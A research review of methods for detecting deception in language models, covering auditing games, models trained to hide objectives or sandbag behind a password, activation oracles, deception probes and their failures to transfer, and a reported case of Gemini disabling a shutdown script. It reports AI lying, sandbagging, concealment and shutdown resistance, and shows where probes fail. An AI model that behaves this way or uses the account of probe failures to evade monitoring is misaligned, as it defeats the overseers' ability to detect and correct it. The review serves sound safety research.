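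A tool can therefore succeed on a trained test model by detecting a trace that natural deception would not leave. Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes this trace harder to detect. When the mixture contained as much unrelated text as original training text, the agents no longer scored above 2 out of 5 on average, the grade for naming the general topic. But the mixture also made some models learn the planted facts less well, so a more realistic test model may have a weaker version of the intended behaviour.

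### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe in *AuditBench*, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how that model was given its objective. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they told people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

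Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later studies used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The successful SAE may have helped largely by letting the agents search for those documents. Auditors couldn't count on having such documents for a deceptive tendency that arose by accident.

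Auditors had more difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The rest were harmless but had been given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Deception probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the odd habits also set them off. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but sometimes improved the harmless models too.

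*AuditBench* is the most informative of these studies about transfer, because it plants the same behaviours in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using either documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This gave one model for each combination, or 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when it had tools that read or alter activations as well as an ordinary chat interface.

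| Method of planting | Training against confession | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The tools helped in only one of the four rows, although all four cover the same 14 behaviours. A plausible explanation for the losses is that noisy output led the agent away from questions it would otherwise have asked. A more capable agent might do better. Still, if a tool's usefulness doesn't carry over from one way of planting a behaviour to another, we have little reason to expect it to carry over to behaviours that weren't planted.

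### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert the activations at marked places in its prompt and ask, for example, what the goal of the model that produced them is. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting the words before or after the activations.

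One test of an oracle needed information that was in the model but not in the text, so it used models with planted secrets, including 20 that hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Ordinary chat made up 90 per cent of the secret-keeping models' training data, which reduces the worry about traces left by fine-tuning.

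This is a well-designed test. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the common worry that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. Here the oracle couldn't simply copy the secret word from the reconstructed text, because the word was not in the prompt.

But with planted secrets, the auditor also has the advantage of knowing that there is a secret and that it is a word. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the best way to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones was to have it score a list of possible answers. Someone looking for an unknown goal has no such list. This makes wrong answers a serious problem, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracle often guesses without indicating uncertainty. A failure to report anything is also hard to interpret. *When Activation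 Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words.

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without needing a question. One language model turns an activation h into a description, and another tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the recovered version, so it doesn't require labels for what h means. But a good reconstruction does not guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment with a similar tool whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

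Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on the model from the 2025 auditing game. Agents using it could find the hidden objective without access to the planted documents, which agents using SAEs had not done reliably. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models, so success depended on the choice of layer, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess.

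The researchers also looked for a belief that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.6 may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and there is no label for this. They therefore made changes that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They also changed to match when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of testing. In real coding sessions, two transcripts (4 per cent) were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

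Three predictions that could have failed were correct, which is respectable evidence that the tool responds to the belief, but this doesn't show how often the tool is right about a particular conversation. In one evaluation, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could count the errors in claims about the text, but not in claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims that matter for deception.

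### Planted secrets and unplanted behaviour

Researchers can sometimes rerun a model to label behaviour that nobody planted in it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. If the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again. A different answer meant that the mark had influenced the model. This label records what the model would have done in other circumstances, and that kind of evidence is needed to distinguish a strategy from a reflex.

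They then tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions revealed the influence. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the tool that raised most other scores didn't raise these. Scores for recovering planted secret words kept rising for most of the training. Someone who judged the tool only by planted secrets would have missed that it had stopped getting better at explaining this unplanted behaviour.

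The comparison is only suggestive, because planting isn't the only difference between the two tasks. Naming a word may be easier than explaining an influence, and the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing also tested cases where a tool the model was using broke, and the model invented a result without admitting it. These cases are closer to deception, but the scores varied too much between training runs to be used to compare versions of the autoencoder.

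Researchers can obtain labels by training a test model to deceive, but this leaves open whether natural deception works in the same way. Checking that would require labelled cases of natural deception, so the extrapolator's circle applies here too.

Training a model on documents that assert a false claim does not guarantee a correct label for deception, because developers still have to check whether the model believes the claim. Smith and colleagues point out that this is no easier than establishing what any other model believes. If the developers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer find out by asking. One remedy is to plant beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, if developers train a model to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, its advice still reveals the belief.

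There is still a strong case for trained test models. They let researchers repeat an experiment, compare tools on equal terms and measure false alarms, which they can't do with a handful of ambiguous natural episodes. Researchers can also find and reduce the models' faults, as the work on fine-tuning traces shows. A tool's failure on a test model is informative when the planted behaviour is at least as easy to find as the natural kind. However, Taylor and colleagues note that directly trained underperformance may be harder to detect than the accidental kind, because the model doesn't need to reason about it in writing.

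Researchers have also used tools that do well on planted behaviour to explain some natural behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The episode did not involve deception, but it shows that researchers can sometimes check a tool's account of natural behaviour against independent evidence.

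Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a label for each statement. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, in which some players hide their identity from the rest. Each should win about half the time. If one gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is probably providing useful information. Researchers would need about 200 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The detector might learn to recognise werewolves instead of lies, so they would have to try it on other games. They would also have to show that it adds information beyond what they could get from reading the players' private notes, which models may need to write to lie well.

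## Whether detectors trained on simple lies recognise other kinds of deception

Labels for deception are unreliable, but several groups have trained detectors on dishonesty that is easy to produce and tested them on harder cases. The results range from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing.

### Apollo Research's probes

The best-known results come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B.

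In the researchers' main training set, a user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same true statement as the reply in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth, so the set contains no lies. They discard the activations for the last five tokens so that the probe only sees the part of the sentence that could still end in a truth or a falsehood. Because the two cases differ only in the instruction, the labels are certain, but they record what the user asked for rather than whether the model lied.

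In the other training set, the model plays people with a reason to lie, such as a student who has handed in an assignment late. GPT-4o labelled 203 of these replies deceptive and 84 honest, and the researchers left out another 84 that were ambiguous. They also used this set to test the first probe.

They then tried two harder situations. In one, the model acted as a trading assistant under pressure to make money and received a merger tip that it could not legally use. It traded on the tip in a quarter of runs and then had to report the trade to its manager. If the model did not admit to the tip in its report, the manager asked whether it had known about the merger, and in 96 per cent of these cases it still did not admit it. In the other situation, the system prompt told the model to *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose, by giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous science and correct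 answers to all others. The table shows how well the probe trained on the instructed pairs did.

| Test | Deceptive replies | Honest replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 203 | 84 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading: report | 336 | 669 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading: manager's question | 630 | 24 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | 420 | 511 | 0.983 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold that only 1 per cent of replies to ordinary requests exceeded. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive replies exceeded it, which is the probe's recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. This makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the ordinary requests had nothing to do with deception. Honest replies in the test scenarios scored much higher than ordinary replies and often exceeded the threshold too. If, in one scenario, 98 of 100 deceptive replies and 60 of 100 honest ones exceeded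 it, recall would be 98 per cent, but 60 of the 158 flagged replies would be honest. The researchers think the probe partly detects whether a conversation relates to deception.

Recall also depended on which layer the probe read. Two layers later, it fell to almost zero on both insider-trading tests, although the probe still ranked deceptive replies above honest ones fairly well.

The choice of training set also mattered. The probe trained on role-play did slightly better on the trading report than the one trained on instructed pairs, but much worse on sandbagging. This is probably because the instructed pairs and the sandbagging prompt both tell the model to be dishonest, which makes them more alike. The two-answer method that had detected sleeper agents, applied here to the question of whether the model was being deceptive, did worse than either probe. Its direction was reversed, with "yes"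 corresponding to honesty, perhaps because many honest replies in these tests admit to earlier misconduct.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not think the probes are robust enough to use as a defence. The probes sometimes treated an honest confession as deceptive, so they may have been tracking morality as well as honesty. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, because the deception was usually blatant and the model being tested often spelled out its plan in its reasoning. Leaving out ambiguous replies may also have made the test easier. The results are good evidence that a probe trained on an instruction to pretend can recognise several kinds of obvious deception in one model.

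### Liars' Bench and scores below chance

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a benchmark that covers a wider range of lies told by open models. It sorts them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its parts:

- Convincing game: the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
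- Gender secret: a model trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret denies knowing it.
- Harmful choice: the user mentions a harmful purpose, and the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question that contradicts what it said elsewhere.
- Hazardous knowledge: the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous, although it has shown that it knows.

Detectors that worked on one part of the benchmark often failed on another, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Moustafa and colleagues report that one probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on hazardous knowledge.

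They found the same thing with their own probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Some probes read the activations during the reply. Others read them after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in. The table gives AUROCs for activations about two-thirds of the way through the model.

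| Training data and activations | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harmful choice | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, reply | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| DolusChat, follow-up | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Half of the test set itself, follow-up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Both follow-up probes read the same kind of activations but differ in their training examples. So the activations contained plenty of information that separated lies from honest answers, but the probe trained on DolusChat did not learn to use it. Some of that information may be specific to each dataset, since a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use any difference between that dataset's lies and honest answers.

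An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87 per cent of the time. Reversing the probe would raise its score on hazardous knowledge to 0.87 but lower its score on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16, so reversing it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. No single type of lie was the best to train on for every test, and a mixture of all three was never the best. SAE latents did about as well as raw activations in a matched comparison on Gemma 2 27B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports errors in the harm-pressure test labels, but random errors would push an AUROC towards 0.5, so they would not explain one as low as 0.13.

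Apollo's own recipe also gave uneven results on another model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten datasets. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689, with 0.984 on the convincing game and 0.374 on one part of MASK, the honesty benchmark. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

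To find out what made the difference, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes that differed in features such as the instructions, the layer and the facts in the replies. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the facts. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A more modest explanation that also fits is that only the instruction separates the two classes in this training set, so changing it changes what the probe learns to separate.

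They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The best of the resulting probes for each dataset averaged 0.797, but choosing it required labels from that dataset. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Knowing what kind of deception to expect seems to help, but not reliably.

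### Language models fine-tuned to detect lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested a different kind of detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They fine-tuned language models to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter, rather than training probes on activations. Their results show whether examples of some lies teach a model to recognise others, but not what a linear probe could find.

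One theory was that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the model itself had not told. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in 12 settings that encourage lying. They first asked a question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer. This review changed about 25 per cent of the labels.

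The settings differ a great deal:

- In one group, drawn from MASK, the model represents a client and denies an embarrassing fact that it states correctly elsewhere.
- In a chess setting, the prompt threatens the model with deletion if it plays too well, and it chooses the worse of two moves.
- In another setting, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a wrong answer with a star beside it and gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star.
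- In the sycophancy settings, the model abandons a stated belief to agree with the user.

Detectors based on Google's Gemma 3 were trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

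Detectors did transfer in a few cases. Those trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on others. Training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could handle pictures made of text characters helped with the chess setting, where the model also feigns inability. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

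Prompting a larger model often worked better than fine-tuning a smaller one. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a plain prompt, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. The comparison with Qwen slightly favours prompting, because each model judged its own lies, so the test sets differ, and because a large model reading transcripts may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5, which supplied the labels.

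Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure to transfer. One is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it follows the star and then explains its choice, the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star. Training cannot make a detector pick up information it has no access to. This would also explain why questions about "the AI" work better, since they require no introspection.

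Many of the labelled lies may also be reflexes, in which a model with little confidence in its answer changes it because of how the user phrased the question. GPT-5 overturned 46 per cent of the labels in one sycophancy setting, which suggests that the original labels often recorded something other than lying. Finally, role-play may change what the model believes, in which case the detector learns to detect a change of context. The researchers did not test these explanations against one another, and different ones may be right for different settings.

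### Truth, obedience and the expected answer

A probe can go wrong in a similar way if two properties always occur together in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this with a game in which a model is given a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

| Speaker | Secret | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
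| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret and the prescribed answer are always equal. A probe trained only on these trials gets exactly the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the same scores give

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

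Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on trials with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth on trials with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Validation on honest cases did not reveal which probes would fail. In another experiment, two probes on Llama 3.1 8B both performed perfectly on ally trials that Jayabahu had held back for testing. When both were tested on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

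This may explain scores such as 0.13 on hazardous knowledge, where the probe may have tracked what the model was supposed to say. Jayabahu did not test that case, and the game is much simpler. Its prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may read a stored copy of it. The remedy also used labelled examples of the model deceiving rivals, and researchers lack such examples for strategic deception.

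von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same kind of confusion in eight published probes. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. At first, each truthful answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

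They also built a test in which the wrong answer follows an instruction and the right one does not. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate (13) as more truthful than [11]. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
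| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's main probe did worse than chance when the prompts were the same. The DolusChat probe did well in that test, but it was almost always wrong when truth conflicted with obedience, even though it had by far the largest training set.

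The researchers trained the new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. They also included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct, so that a probe that tracked obedience would fail during training. The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. Its scores on the characters were also at least 0.900 with the other two models.

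This is the clearest success here for labels anyone can look up. A reference book is enough to label a city or a chemical symbol, and the probe still worked on conspiracy theories and medieval medicine. But the test covers falsehoods, not intent to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model normally says as an assistant, even if the model is just speaking in character. Other confusions probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the follow-up probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

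### Restricting a probe to directions that transfer

Another approach keeps the same training examples but limits which directions the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Apollo's role-play data and tested them on Apollo's other three datasets, using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

They first computed the *principal components* of the training activations. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe trained on labelled examples from the test dataset did well using only the first 100 components, so those components contained enough information. A probe trained on role-play had difficulty because it gave too much weight to the wrong components.

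To see whether a better choice of components existed, they added components one at a time, each time picking the one that most improved the score on the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. With between 8 and 15 components, the probe scored close to one trained on the test dataset. This shows that a good choice exists, but the search needs labels from the test dataset, so it can't be used to find one for unlabelled deception.

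Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose the components without those labels. A language model described how the training examples that scored highest on each component differed from those that scored lowest, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

| Method | Insider trading: report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play probe | 0.706 | 0.606 |
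| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the trading report, the ordinary probe scored 0.706 and the best choice scored 0.929. The descriptions raised the score to 0.881, closing 78 per cent of that gap. On sandbagging, they closed only 25 per cent. The third dataset, in which the manager asks about the merger, was not very informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

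The gain on the trading report is large, and the method needs no labelled examples of the new kind of deception. But this result comes from one small model and one training set. The method also works worst on sandbagging, which differs most from the training data and is where help is most needed.

Some results give more support to a common representation. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that transfers between model families, ways of eliciting lies, and languages. Activations from different models have different lengths, so the study describes each one by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. A probe built on Qwen then worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Padding the honest prompts to the length of the lie prompts did not remove the signal across languages.

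That rules out prompt length as the explanation, but the probe may still be detecting the request to lie. A probe that detects such requests could transfer perfectly from prompts asking for a lie in English to prompts asking for one in French. The study is therefore good evidence that models represent prompted lying in similar ways, but weaker evidence about models that lie without being asked.

### Latents labelled "deception"

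With SAEs, researchers can search the learned latents for one that already seems to represent deception, instead of training a detector on lies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength while biding one's time.

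Some of these latents affected what the model did. When the researchers fixed the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word. The model said it had, although it could not forget a word that was still in its input. Among the latents active just before the reply, the researchers found one for internal conflict. Strengthening it made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Strengthening a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

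Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model may have latents for lies because it has learned about lying, which is different from being able to lie or actually lying. The examples that most strongly activated these latents included film dialogue and online discussions about other people's schemes. The researchers said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such latents respond when a model lies. The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide their allegiance, and put each model in a position where admitting its role would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a couple of times.

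One study used public SAEs for Gemma 2 to check latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most did not activate during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the study turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model continued to lie, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

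Feature absorption could partly explain why the latents did not activate. The labels may also be wrong, or the model may treat a false claim in a party game as a legitimate move rather than deception. The samples were too small to distinguish between these explanations. But the experiment shows that a latent's label is a poor reason to expect the latent to detect lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels and compared all the latents together in an insider-trading scenario. Plots of the activations clearly separated two groups of responses, but these were replies that carried out a trade and replies that refused, not lies and honest replies. The latents that differed most between the groups concerned topics such as securities regulation and quantities in data tables.

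*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, July 2026) found latents that change deceptive behaviour. It used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer component's output from its input, so they can be used to trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. The system prompt gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and said the word had to stay hidden, and the user then asked for it. The researchers counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

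They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the connections towards the output, and kept the 112 latents that changed the model's behaviour when steered. Steering a latent up or down replaced its value x with x + 5x or x − 5x, so a value of 2 became 12 or −8. Pushing the ten most common latents down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it. Pushing them up made it hide the word in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding it, so pushing these latents up does not reliably make the model more deceptive.

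Two latents, for confidentiality and for obscuring information, were connected to many of the others. Steering just these two down made the model reveal the word every time, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent of the time for other pairs. But the high figure for the other pairs suggests that strong steering can also disrupt the instruction to keep the secret. The task is also closer to confidentiality than to lying, since the model is following its system prompt and can refuse to reveal the word without making a false statement.

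The groups probably disagree partly because they chose their latents differently. Lim and colleagues selected latents by their effect on behaviour, while DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on labels. In Templeton and colleagues' test with the forgotten word, one of the latents that worked was labelled as internal conflict, and the researchers found it by looking at which latents were active at the time. Earlier work on steering and on latents for desperation also found that descriptions are a poor guide to what a latent does. The groups also used different models, tasks and steering strengths, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

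### Labels, models and tasks

Random labelling errors limit the score that any detector can reach. Suppose a share e of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong at random. In a pair made up of one example labelled as a lie and one labelled honest, both labels are right with probability (1 − e)², and a perfect detector ranks the pair correctly. If only one label is wrong, both examples are really of the same kind and the detector is right half the time. Its measured AUROC is therefore

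(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached 0.95 on lie types in the training data but about 0.75 on new ones. Random labelling errors can probably explain only a small part of this drop. A quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for a perfect detector to score 0.75, and the 0.95 result means the random error rate is probably no more than about 5 per cent. Consistent errors are a more serious possibility. If the labels treat every false line in a role-play as a lie, a detector can learn to spot role-play and score well on it without learning anything that applies to sandbagging.

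Detection performance also varies between models. Apollo's method had an AUROC of 0.983 on sandbagging with Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.518 when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging for monitoring future models, but detectors can still fail on large models. Apollo's probes failed the obedience test on the same 70-billion-parameter model that had given them their best results.

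Cooney and colleagues also separated the kind of lie from how it was produced, by prompting or by training. They found little evidence that most existing trained test models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, so they trained 13 of their own. These models acknowledged their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and denied it in their replies. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the reasoning to verify the lies.

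One comparison kept the behaviour the same but varied whether a prompt or training had produced it. A probe based on the question "Did you lie?" worked well when a prompt told the model to conceal the user's gender, but its performance collapsed when the model had been trained to do so. Apollo's probe failed in both cases. If strategic deception arises during training, it will resemble the trained cases in at least one way, because no prompt will ask for it.

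## Judging a transfer claim step by step

A claim that a result will hold for deception usually depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others. An overall verdict such as "promising" doesn't show which ones are weak. The procedure below adapts comparative process tracing, Steel's method for extrapolating between species, to features inside a language model. Like the aflatoxin research, it compares the stand-in and the target at the few stages where a difference would change the conclusion.

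### The seven steps

1. State the claim. Name the convenient feature, the target concept, the model and the tool, and say whether a detector, a method, a failure or a fact about representation should carry over. Include a figure that could prove wrong, such as the share of deceptive replies a detector will catch.
2. List the stages from input to representation to readout to behaviour. The readout is whatever the tool reports, such as a probe's score or a latent's value.
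3. Find the differences between the feature and the target that would overturn the claim.
4. Check the stages that researchers can observe without labels for the target.
5. Test the claim on intermediate concepts, which are closer to the target than the original feature but still have labels.
6. Predict the results in advance, and compare the tool with a simple baseline.
7. Decide what action the evidence warrants.

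Steel advises researchers to compare late stages, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. When a toxin passes through the body, the last stage is the disease. In a language model, the representation leads both to the model's reply and to the probe's score, which has no effect on the reply. The last stage is the behaviour for a claim about steering but the score for a claim about detection, so two lies that look alike in a transcript may still get different scores.

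Some differences between activations disappear before the last stage. For example, (5, 0, 0) and (0, 3.75, 9) are far apart, but a probe with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives both a strength of 3. A detector can therefore transfer between two kinds of lie that the model represents quite differently, as long as their activations match along the probe's direction.

Researchers can check a fair amount without target labels. They know how they trained the tool. They can change a prompt and see whether the readout changes as it should, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they made test prompts more realistic. If deception is rare in ordinary traffic, nearly every flag there is false, so they can estimate a detector's false-positive rate as roughly the share of replies it flags.

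There is no such shortcut for measuring recall. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, someone would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen replies to find 30 deceptive ones, and would also have to recognise them.

An intermediate test is most informative when it changes one thing at a time. Cooney and colleagues, for example, varied only whether a prompt or training had made a model conceal its user's gender. A new dataset, by contrast, usually changes the subject, the style of prompt and the kind of lie at once.

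An investigation in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, illustrates the sixth step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers started with the method that took the least effort, reading the model's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They didn't need to examine its activations. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation did not hold for every model.

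Google DeepMind also recommends stating predictions in terms of behaviour. "Steering along this direction makes the model blackmail more often" is better evidence than "this latent has an effect, and its top examples suggest that it represents awareness of being tested". The second statement relies on someone's interpretation of the top examples, and in the spelling work, reading the top examples did not reveal the gap at "short".

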